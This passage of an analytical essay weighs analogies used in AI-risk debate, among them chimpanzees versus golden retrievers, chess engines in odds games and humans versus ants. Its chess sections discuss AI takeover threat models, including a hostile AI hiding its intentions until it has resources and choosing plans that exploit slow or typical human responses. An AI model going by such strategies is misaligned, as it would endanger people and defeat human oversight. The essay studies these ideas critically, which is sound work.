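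Other people defended analogies as a quick way to find out where a disagreement lies. A single question about the retriever, for example, exposed the issue of what training selects for. In the interview, Wiblin wondered whether pictures at this level were what drove people's views. Cotra agreed they were worth debating, but she called analogies "really leaky" and said the field desperately needed experiments to tell the possibilities apart.

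Barnett wanted people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself, but several critics doubted that anyone can. He had called his own expectation, that AI will form within human society and fit into it, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Some readers thought his wording made AI systems sound like children. He answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not as an argument, which is fair. The objection to "extrapolation" is harder to answer. Anyone who extrapolates from today's language models to a superintelligence uses the models as the source of an analogy and infers that the superintelligence will share some of their features. The analogy may be a good one, because people may build both in similar ways, but it still needs a reason to think that whatever makes the models manageable now will persist in far more capable systems. One critic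 thought that sources of this kind call for the most caution, because they seem so natural that people become overconfident.

### Two senses of "plausible"

Barnett wrote that the chimpanzee analogy conveys the "logical possibility" of misalignment but not its "plausibility". A critic replied that one person's logical possibility is another's plausibility. They could have avoided some of this disagreement by distinguishing two senses of "plausible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls probabilistic and modal.

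In the probabilistic sense, plausibility comes in degrees, and an analogy that makes a claim more plausible makes it more probable. In the modal sense, which Bartha's test uses, a claim either passes an initial screening or fails it, and passing takes more than being possible. In 1769, for example, Joseph Priestley considered why a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence on anything inside it. Gravity behaves the same way inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and it weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical force does too. Many other laws were compatible with what people knew about electricity, but the analogy gave them a reason to examine this one.

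Charles Darwin used both senses in a letter of May 1860 to his old teacher John Henslow. Breeders had changed domestic animals and plants by choosing which ones to breed from, and Darwin thought nature might do something similar. He wrote that this analogy, together with what people knew about variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then proposed to test whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. So he treated the hypothesis as slightly probable and worth investigating, and he expected most of the support for it to come from the facts. Some historians reject this reading of how Darwin used the analogy, but it is a good model of claiming no more than an analogy can support.

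The chimpanzee example supports Cotra's case by showing that misalignment is possible. It refutes the general claim that anything people raise with care will be safe. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, however many golden retrievers are friendly.

The chimpanzee analogy also gives some reason to take misalignment seriously, because the keepers couldn't see or choose the chimp's motives, and AI developers may be in the same position. But selection for good behaviour made golden retrievers safe, and developers select for good behaviour too, so the retriever analogy gives some reason to take the opposite outcome seriously. Both hypotheses can deserve investigation even though they are incompatible.

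The chimpanzee and golden retriever outcomes can't both be more likely than not. To judge which is more likely, we would need to know how often selecting for good behaviour also produces good motives in AI systems, and we can't learn that from the animals. One defender of the analogies pointed out that seven of the ten people Barnett quoted put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent or less, and concluded that they were only trying to show it was plausible. But someone who puts the chance at 40 per cent is claiming far more than that the matter deserves investigation, and needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

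### What an analogy can do to a probability

It is surprisingly hard to say how an analogy could be evidence at all. On the Bayesian account, people hold beliefs with some probability and revise them as evidence comes in. If *H* is a hypothesis, *E* is a piece of evidence and *K* is everything the person already knows, then *E* supports *H* when

Pr(*H* | *E* and *K*) > Pr(*H* | *K*)

In words, *H* is more probable given the evidence than without it. Let *H* be the hypothesis that an AI system which behaves well in training will later turn on its makers, and let *E* be the fact that chimps have attacked the people who raised them. Most people who hear Cotra's comparison already know this about chimps, so *E* is part of their background knowledge *K* and doesn't raise the probability of *H*. The encyclopedia describes two more difficulties. It may be impossible to express a whole analogy as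 a single statement *E*, and a completely new hypothesis may have no prior probability to raise.

Someone might try to get around this by adopting a rule, such as adding a few percentage points whenever a good analogy comes to mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to all rules that raise a probability without new evidence, because a person who follows one will regard as fair a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

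Analogies help to set the prior probability, which is how likely a person thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the evidence. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that an analogy can show a hypothesis to be serious, meaning that its prior is high enough for later observations to make it the favourite. Suppose that researchers observe something that is 100 times as likely if a hypothesis *H* is true as if it is false. A person who started at one in a million moves to about one in 10,000 and can go on ignoring *H*. The same evidence moves a person who started at one in 20 to about 84 per cent.

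This works only for hypotheses that are new to the person. Someone who has had an opinion about AI risk for years has already set a prior. Some Bayesians therefore let people revise their priors without new evidence when they see a new implication of a fact they already knew, as archaeologists do when they reinterpret finds from earlier digs. For example, a person may have known about chimp attacks for decades without connecting them with AI. But these Bayesians have no rule for how far the probability should move. If the chimpanzee analogy raises a listener's probability by ten percentage points, the theory allows the golden retriever analogy to lower it by the same amount.

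Sometimes the source of an analogy does supply new evidence, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Physicists can't get close to a black hole to look for Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts, but they can build a "dumb hole", a laboratory system such as a flowing fluid that traps sound as a black hole traps light. They use the same mathematics to describe both. In 2017 Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued that observing the counterpart of Hawking radiation in a dumb hole can be evidence about real black holes, given certain further assumptions. The observation would be new, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise. Crowther and her colleagues objected that the experiment is evidence about black holes only if the mathematics used to predict Hawking radiation describes them, and nobody knows whether it does.

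The experiments Cotra wanted have the same advantage. She hoped that researchers would train a system under a less knowledgeable overseer, punish it for cheating, and see whether it cheated again once it could get away with it. Nobody knows the result beforehand, so it could change a probability estimate, which a familiar story about a chimp can't do. A version of Crowther's objection applies here too, because someone would have to show that the small system and a superintelligence acquire their motives in the same way.

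### How analogies persuade without evidence

People often change their minds when they hear an irrelevant comparison. Thomas Gilovich reported three experiments on this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). When 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, they gave higher ratings if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Gilovich also asked 42 political science students what should be done about an imaginary international crisis. Irrelevant details that recalled either Munich or Vietnam influenced their recommendations. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, is the usual argument for standing up to an aggressor, and Vietnam is the usual warning against getting involved. The groups were small, but the coaches were judging players in their own sport, so expertise evidently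 didn't protect them.

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor for crime affects how people want to deal with it. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, and everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then cage or kill it. Other participants read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison, in a text that called crime either a beast or a virus. Most people favoured tougher enforcement whichever version they read, but those who read the beast version were more likely to favour it.

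In one experiment, the two versions differed by a single word, and neither word gave any information about the causes of crime in Addison. Even so, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a difference in opinion larger than the existing difference between Democrats and Republicans. Participants rarely mentioned the metaphor when they explained their choices, and pointed to the crime statistics instead. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found the effect even in people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

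Later results are less clear. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a 2014 follow-up by another group, added a version of the text with no metaphor and found no difference between the beast and the virus. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement, whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with new experiments in which the metaphors still had an influence. They found that public opinion about crime had shifted since 2011, and that people now understood one of the policy options differently. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found a framing effect after accounting for current attitudes. An effect that appears only after such adjustments is probably smaller and more fragile than the original comparison with party politics suggests.

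These experiments give some support to Barnett's fear that an analogy can leave people with beliefs that nobody argued for. However, they concern football, diplomacy and crime, so applying them to AI is itself an argument by analogy. Researchers have begun to study AI directly. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public on a large scale, on the grounds that people find it hard to state their attitudes to a new technology outright. These metaphors are evidence about the people who supplied them, but testing whether wording changes opinions requires varying the wording, as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) did. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material like that found online. Researchers randomly assigned them packets that either did or did not describe AI in human terms. This design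 can separate the effect of the wording from participants' existing opinions, which nobody can do by watching a public debate about chimps and retrievers.

People have some defence against a metaphor once they notice it. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants to compare both metaphors in the first of their 2013 experiments, the participants could tell that the virus favoured social reform and the beast favoured enforcement. One reply to Barnett proposed a similar habit for debates about AI, saying that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain why AI is closer to one than to the other.

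## Chess engines: does greater skill decide the outcome?

People draw two conclusions from the strength of chess engines. The first is that you can predict you will lose to a much stronger player without predicting any of the moves. The second is that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The second needs much more support, though it is often treated as a simple application of the first. It holds only if the features that make skill decisive in chess are also present in the real world.

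### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued for the first conclusion in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would guess whatever move looked best to him, whichever man was playing. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will probably win.

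His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving. To be confident, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

The chess argument is a reply to people who won't take the danger seriously until someone explains exactly how a superintelligence would defeat us. Anyone who could predict an engine's winning moves would play as well as the engine, so our failure to think of a way a superintelligence could win is poor evidence that there isn't one.

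Readers objected that we can make such predictions about things with no intelligence. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but everyone knows gravity will bring it to the hole. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader who gave the thermostat example added that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, and expect him to beat ordinary masters because he has done it so often.

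No superintelligence has a record of conflicts with humanity. The airport example has a similar gap, because the passenger has to know that the driver knows the city. In the same way, we would have to know that a superintelligence can win this kind of conflict, but that is what the second conclusion is meant to establish.

### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

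*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game. A player who is 400 rating points ahead expects about 0.91, or ten times the opponent's score, and each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the engine Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. The 818-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991 per game, so Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 112 games, probably from two draws. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, which would give Carlsen one point in 86 games.

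These figures are for games in which both sides start with all their pieces. In a conflict between humanity and a new AI system, humanity would start with far more people, money and weapons. Chess players have long made up for unequal skill by playing odds games, in which the stronger player starts with some pieces removed. A player who gives queen odds starts without a queen.

### An amateur with an extra queen

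Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought discussing the details was pointless because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In 2023 the blogger titotal tested the comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing odds games against Stockfish 14. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. The Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game without odds.

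With queen odds he won his first three games and lost only one of ten. He avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so he began with 39 points to the engine's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave him with 27 points to 18, increasing his advantage from 30 to 50 per cent. The engine would also have fewer pieces to set traps with.

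When Stockfish started without its two bishops, he won two games out of four. Rook odds were much harder, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so he was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. He lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. With knight odds, he lost every game.

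He then worked out how strong a player would have to be to do as well against Stockfish from a level start. If *p* is the score per game, the Elo formula gives this rating as 3549 + 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Two of his three figures are about right, but the one for rook odds is too low:

| Stockfish starts without | His win rate | His equivalent rating | Rating from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
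| a rook | about 2% | 2750 | 2870 |
| two bishops | about 50% | 3549 | 3549 |
| the queen | about 90% | 3900 | 3930 |

A rating of 2750 would correspond to a score of about 1 per cent. If we count his draw as half a point, he scored 1.5 out of 50 at rook odds, which gives a rating of about 2945. The samples are too small to estimate ratings this precisely. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate from about 7 to 93 per cent.

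titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have such an advantage, since the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. He added that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent one that wasn't. But he didn't claim to know what the real equivalent of a queen would be, and he listed several features of the world that favour the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology and betrayal.

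titotal's results show that greater skill doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position, which refutes Miles's remark if we take it literally. They are much weaker evidence about how large an advantage people would need. By the formula, the extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman as saying that a knight is worth about 600 points to a player rated 1800, and less to weaker players, because they blunder pieces so often. When titotal was a child, his father used to beat him at queen odds. It would be strange if a queen were worth so much to an amateur, so perhaps Stockfish was playing these games badly.

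### Engines trained for odds games

Some of titotal's readers suspected the same thing. Stockfish's developers hadn't designed it to start a queen down, and it looks for moves that succeed even against the best replies, though amateurs seldom find those replies. An engine built for odds games might do much better.

Volunteers soon built one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. At first they used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the engine played worse as more pieces were missing. It played especially badly without bishops, because the network evaluated those positions as though the bishops were still there.

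The volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. In the training games, a Leela network started with fewer pieces than its opponent, a network that imitated human play. According to Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, training took between 100,000 and about 500,000 games per network, and would have taken millions if the volunteers hadn't started from a strong existing network. Kaufman ran the resulting programs on his home computers, and anyone could play them on the website Lichess.

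In May 2025 the version for knight odds, LeelaKnightOdds, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14 points to 2. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost the other 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win. In his two other matches, Nakamura drew with the queen-odds version at bullet chess, which is even faster, but lost to the rook-odds version by 9.5 to 4.5, although he had expected the larger handicap to help him more (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

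Online games may overstate the programs' strength. The blog post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win consistently, and that they play worse than usual because they copy the program's fast pace. Readers added that people may resign too early, because nothing is at stake and the program always accepts a rematch.

A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 avoided most of these problems. The players met at a chess club, the organisers offered prize money and took steps to prevent cheating, and each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so its score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a rating of about 2321 by the Elo formula. Many of the players were young and probably stronger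 than their ratings, which would make the result more impressive. Leela moved at blitz speed (a few minutes for a whole game) and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent on Lichess, which measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something, while the winners usually managed to simplify them.

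The queen-odds version contrasts most clearly with titotal's games. In 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project put this version's strength at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the players had. Against an opponent rated 2000, the Elo formula gives an 1100-rated player about one point in 180 games. titotal, whose Lichess rating in longer games was 1600, would score 9 per cent. With the same extra queen, he won about 90 per cent of his games against Stockfish. The programs improved again after 2024, and by December 2025 the project reported that people needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even at blitz.

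An extra queen is therefore worth much less than titotal's experiment suggested. His general conclusion still holds, since Leela also loses if the handicap is large enough. But nobody could have used the engine's rating in ordinary chess to work out how large the handicap must be. Stockfish beat the standard version of Leela in a match in April 2025, yet odds networks based on Leela play far better than Stockfish when starting a queen down. So an advantage that is enough against one AI system may not be enough against another that is no more capable in general but has trained for that situation.

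### Playing against a fallible opponent

The odds programs do better because they look for moves that work against human opponents. A post on Lichess explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be outguessed, but gains nothing from an opponent who always picks rock. Picking paper every time would exploit that opponent, but it is risky because the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

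In a lost position, no move saves the game against perfect play. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, therefore argued that the only useful meaning of "strongest move" there is the move with the best practical chance against an imperfect opponent. Another forum member disagreed, because any method of evaluating positions will still rank some moves above others. That is true, but a ranking that assumes perfect replies may put the best trap near the bottom.

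Searching further ahead can even make an ordinary engine worse at odds games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes the problem and a solution. An engine like Leela explores a tree of possible continuations, returning most often to the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. Suppose a trap works only if the opponent makes a natural-looking mistake. After a short search, the engine still rates that mistake as a likely reply, but after a longer one it finds the correct reply, drops the trap and plays a safer move that also loses.

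Search-contempt prevents this by limiting how well the imagined opponent plays. The program searches normally until it has examined an opponent's position a set number of times, which Joshi calls *N*scl. It then fixes the proportions in which it has tried the possible replies, and goes on sampling them in those proportions. If it tried reply *a* *N*scl(*a*) times before that point, the probability of choosing it afterwards is

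*P*(*a*) = *N*scl(*a*)/*N*scl

For example, if the limit is 10 and the program has tried the natural mistake seven times, it will keep choosing that reply 70 per cent of the time, even after its search shows why that reply is bad. It still searches normally for its own moves.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
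|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computation helped ordinary search at first and then harmed it, but it kept helping search-contempt. This new method added about 150 rating points against people online.

This weakens the common reassurance that any AI plan to seize power would fail if people responded well. Joshi's ordinary search rejects plans for the same reason, and it is the worse way to play from behind. A system in a weak position would do better to choose a plan that works if people respond as they usually do. Kaufman's point that weaker players benefit less from extra pieces also applies here, because governments have enormous resources but may be slow to agree on how to use them.

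However, the odds programs needed a good imitation of their opponents and a great many practice games. Researchers can build the imitation from records of human chess, but there are no comparable records of how governments respond to an AI trying to take control. An AI system trained on human writing might still know a lot about how people behave, but whether that would be enough is an open question that the chess results don't help answer.

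### Time to think

Leela plays quickly however long the game is, so extra time mostly helps the human player. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when players had three minutes and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and Leela's performance dropped by over a hundred points, although the players had also gained experience by then. The extra second helped because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Even so, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14.

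Thinking time has a larger effect in longer games. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and 2321 in Jerusalem, where players had 90 minutes. The difference of nearly 600 points is somewhat more than the usual estimate of about 500 between blitz and slow chess. The comparison is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different. Kaufman thought that Nakamura and the knight-odds version would be about evenly matched with ten minutes each plus five seconds per move.

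One reader of titotal's post thought AI systems would be so much faster than people that we would be like plants to them. If so, the blitz results would be the better guide. But a conflict has slow steps, such as building factories and moving equipment, and a system that depends on people for these steps has to wait for them to finish. The blitz results fit an attack on computer networks better than a war that lasts for years.

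People in these matches also played alone, and the organisers tried to exclude anyone who used an engine. In a real conflict, people could consult each other and use other AI systems, as titotal suggested. Using those systems would be a major advantage if they were reliable, but dangerous if they weren't.

### Which features of chess carry over

The five questions for judging an analogy begin with what exactly the conclusion is. Chess supports the modest conclusion that we could lose to a superintelligence without seeing how. The stronger conclusion, that we would lose, depends on whatever makes skill decisive in chess. At least five features of the game help to do so:

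| Feature of chess | Does it hold for AI and the world? |
|---|---|
| The rules are fixed | No. Either side can find new technologies and tactics |
| Both players see the whole board | No. Both sides keep secrets, and much is unknown to everyone |
| Practice is cheap | Partly. It is cheap for tasks such as programming, but not for seizing power |
| One side's win is the other's loss | Unknown. This depends on what the AI system is trying to do |
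| Neither player can avoid the game | No. People can decide not to build a system, and a system can wait |

The argument could fail completely if the analogy doesn't hold for goals. Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows that Kasparov wants to win, and an engine's programmers decide what counts as winning. People's disagreement about superintelligence is in large part about what it would try to do, and we can't settle that by looking at how well engines play. The chess analogy can at most show what would happen if a conflict began.

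Chess players also have to play. This difference from a real conflict matters almost as much, and it could favour either side. In an odds game, both players know from the first move that they are opponents, and the engine has to start with whatever pieces it has. People have options that no chess player has, such as refusing to give a system access to anything important. But another of titotal's readers pointed out that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. If it could hide its intentions until it had gathered resources, it would begin the conflict with a smaller handicap or none.

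Practice gives engines a big advantage. Joshi reports that AlphaZero learned from 44 million games against itself, and losing a game did no harm. A system that tried to seize power and failed might never get another chance. It could still practise the separate skills it needed, such as writing software or persuading people, but it couldn't learn from millions of complete attempts.

The analogy also compares skill at chess with general ability, although an engine is good only at chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the smartest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. A superintelligence wouldn't have this limitation, which would make it more dangerous than an engine. But there is no Elo scale for running a country or winning a war, and nobody can say what chance of victory a given lead in intelligence would provide.

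Chess comes to mind easily partly because machines have beaten people at it thoroughly. Noughts and crosses would give a different impression, since a child who knows the game can draw with any opponent, however intelligent.

### Strong players with blind spots

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* uses the engine differently. It describes a type of position called a fortress, where White has extra pieces but can't get them past Black's defences. Beginners can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish gives White a winning score until the game is close to 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, when the rules allow a draw. Stockfish still beats every human. The post concludes that an AI system could likewise defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

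Stockfish won its April 2025 match against Leela. The Spectator described a game from that match in which Stockfish evaluated its own position as almost certainly winning, but Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, and Stockfish never broke through.

An AI system that fails at some tasks won't necessarily lose a conflict, because its opponents may be unable to make the conflict depend on those tasks. Fortresses are rare in chess, and one reader explained that Stockfish's developers test every change in large numbers of games and have usually found that recognising fortresses wasn't worth the added complexity. A person who starts from an equal position against Stockfish will seldom survive long enough to build one.

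Avoiding defeat is easier with extra material. Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, posted three of his blitz games under Kaufman's report of the Nakamura match. He played them against the rook-odds version of Leela, which starts without a rook, and all three were draws. He blocked the position with pawns, and in two of the games he then moved his king back and forth between the same two squares for dozens of moves. Three games are very few, and he may have lost others. Leela also tends to accept a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. But a much weaker player with an extra rook evidently has some chance of avoiding defeat by keeping the position blocked instead of trying to win.

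Humanity might be content with a draw of this kind, in which people keep their advantage and an AI system can't improve its position. But outside chess, either side might invent a way to break the deadlock, and a superintelligence would probably find one first.

### Is the world more like a bigger board or like the weather?

Some people think greater intelligence is more decisive in the world than in chess. Davidmanheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can mostly follow what AlphaZero is doing when they watch its games. He contrasts this with the possibility that intelligence in other areas has no such limit and could reach levels we can't understand at all.

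One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in total, reported beating Leela within about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. That left Leela with only its king, queen, rooks and pawns, so it had few ways to cause trouble. The reader expected to lose if Leela were instead missing its queen and a knight, because it would have two more pieces to work with, even though both handicaps are worth 12 points on the usual scale. The reader concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful when there are more possibilities to search. Real conflicts have far more possibilities than any chess position.

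A comment on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues the opposite. People act in the world under great uncertainty, so greater intelligence may help only on average and over a long time. A meteorologist who had to predict the weather on a single day next year would do little better than anyone else, and even a far more intelligent forecaster would need an absurd amount of information to do well. The commenter thinks that if a struggle for control of the world happens only once, the more intelligent side might not win.

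Both arguments can be right about different kinds of conflict. The forecaster has to commit to an answer a year ahead. Yudkowsky's friend driving to the airport also faces uncertainty from traffic and closed roads, but can take another street after each obstacle. Skill overcomes uncertainty much more easily when there are many chances to correct mistakes. A superintelligence that could try things quietly, see what happened and try again would be like the driver. If its first serious mistake would expose it and lead people to shut it down, its situation would be closer to the forecaster's.

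## Humans and ants: would a far more capable agent disregard us?

Unlike the chess comparison, the comparison with ants doesn't assume that an AI system is already trying to beat us. People destroy anthills without having anything against ants, and a superintelligence might destroy us in the same way, because we happened to live where it wanted to build.

### Hawking's anthill

The best-known version of the ant analogy comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to Reddit users, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher of AI wrote that classes kept returning to the Terminator, and that the press made Hawking sound as if he believed in evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who probably doesn't hate ants but would still let the water cover an anthill.

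This example is enough to refute anyone who thinks that only a hostile machine could harm us. To show that a superintelligence would actually treat us like this, we need to know whether the causes of the flood have counterparts in the target. Hesse's two columns help to separate them:

| Builders and ants (source) | A superintelligence and people (target) |
|---|---|
| The builders are far more capable than the ants | It is far more capable than people, by definition |
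| The builders want the land where the ants live | It may want land, energy or materials that people need |
| The builders don't care about the ants | Unknown |
| The builders gain nothing by sparing the ants | Unknown |
| The ants can't negotiate with the builders | People can talk to AI systems |
| The builders flood the anthill | ⇒ It may destroy what people live on |

The flood happens because the builders want the land, don't care about the ants and gain nothing by sparing them. Their greater ability matters only because it lets them build a dam that the ants can't stop. We can write their decision as a comparison of costs. They leave the anthill alone if

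*V* + *G* + *R* > *C*

*C* is what Hawking's builders would lose by leaving the ants their land. *V* is how much they value the ants for their own sake, *G* is what they gain from having the ants alive, and *R* is the effort needed to overcome the ants' resistance. For the builders, *V*, *G* and *R* are all close to zero, so even a small *C* is enough reason to destroy the anthill. People disagree about all four quantities for a superintelligence.

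A biologist who questioned Hawking doubted that an AI system would compete with us for anything. Species compete because natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced as much as they could, and an AI system has no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a very intelligent system would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it achieve that goal. If Omohundro is right, *C* is above zero for a superintelligence too. But his argument is about how goals lead to plans, and it doesn't depend on how humans treat ants.

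### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with us instead of pushing us aside. A common retort is "We don't trade with ants," which suggests that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take whatever they have. Katja Grace disagrees in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), because ants could mostly offer us work. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops, dig small tunnels or carry glue to a crack in a wall. Nobody can force them to do this work.

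Ants would also be cheap to hire. Grace estimates that a million of them eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5 kg carcass in three weeks moves about 70 g a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Grace says these are guesses, but the ants could do much worse than she supposes and still be worth the money.

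She thinks the real obstacle is communication. People can't explain a job to ants or offer them a wage, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple agreement would benefit both sides. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, we wouldn't need to poison them.

AI systems can already talk to us. This difference is critical if the analogy is used to argue that a superintelligence would never cooperate with people, because the main thing that prevents people and ants from cooperating is that they can't talk to each other. It weakens Hawking's conclusion much less, since the builders flood the anthill to get the land, and they would still want the land if ants could speak. China's Three Gorges Dam flooded people's homes and forced more than a million to move, even though they could talk to the authorities.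 But the government could warn and resettle them, which nobody does for ants.

Language might not be enough for trade. One critic of Grace's argument thought that talking ants would still be useless as spies, because they couldn't understand a question about whether a rival navy was building submarines. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines memoirs written by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can explain where to find food and where the predators are, but not infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. Grace's answer to worries of this kind is that a useful bargain needs few concepts, and that even "Go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a lot.

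Grace also concedes that our position is worse than the ants' in one respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI system may eventually do everything that people do. It would probably also be better than we are at working out how to communicate with ants, so it might still want to trade with them after it no longer wanted to trade with us. She replies that an AI system could become very powerful long before it could do without us. That would give us some time, though she doesn't claim to know how much.

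Mosquitoes make a harder test than ants because they do us serious harm. In a later discussion, a commenter imagined giving them stored blood in return for never biting anyone. Both species would gain, and the only obstacle is that we can't make the offer. Another commenter answered that people may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out, and might do it even if they could make a deal. Being able to bargain helps the weaker side only if the stronger side would give up less by bargaining than by eliminating the weaker side.

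### Chips and meals

Economists have a well-known reason to think that a much less productive partner is still worth having. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it makes one fewer chip for each meal it produces, while the person makes only half a chip fewer. Economists call this the person's comparative advantage in meals.

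Now suppose the AI system running the machine wants two meals. If it makes them itself, it gives up two chips. If it buys them from the person for one and a half chips, it saves half a chip. The person earns one and a half chips for an hour's work, but could have made only one chip in that time. Both are better off, and would be even if the machine were a thousand times faster at both jobs. Both gain at any price between half a chip and one chip per meal. As the economics website Econlib notes, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain.

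It also doesn't determine whether the person can live on the proceeds. In a ten-hour day the person makes 20 meals and can sell them for at most 20 chips, since the AI system can make a meal itself by giving up one chip. Suppose that growing a day's food and heating a home takes land and energy that could run a second machine for an hour. That machine would make 100 chips, so the AI system would pay up to 100 chips for the land and energy, which is more than the person can offer. Selling meals still leaves the person better off than making chips would, but 20 chips a day isn't enough to live on.

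The result is different if the person owns the land, because they don't have to outbid the machine for it. They can farm it or rent out part of it.

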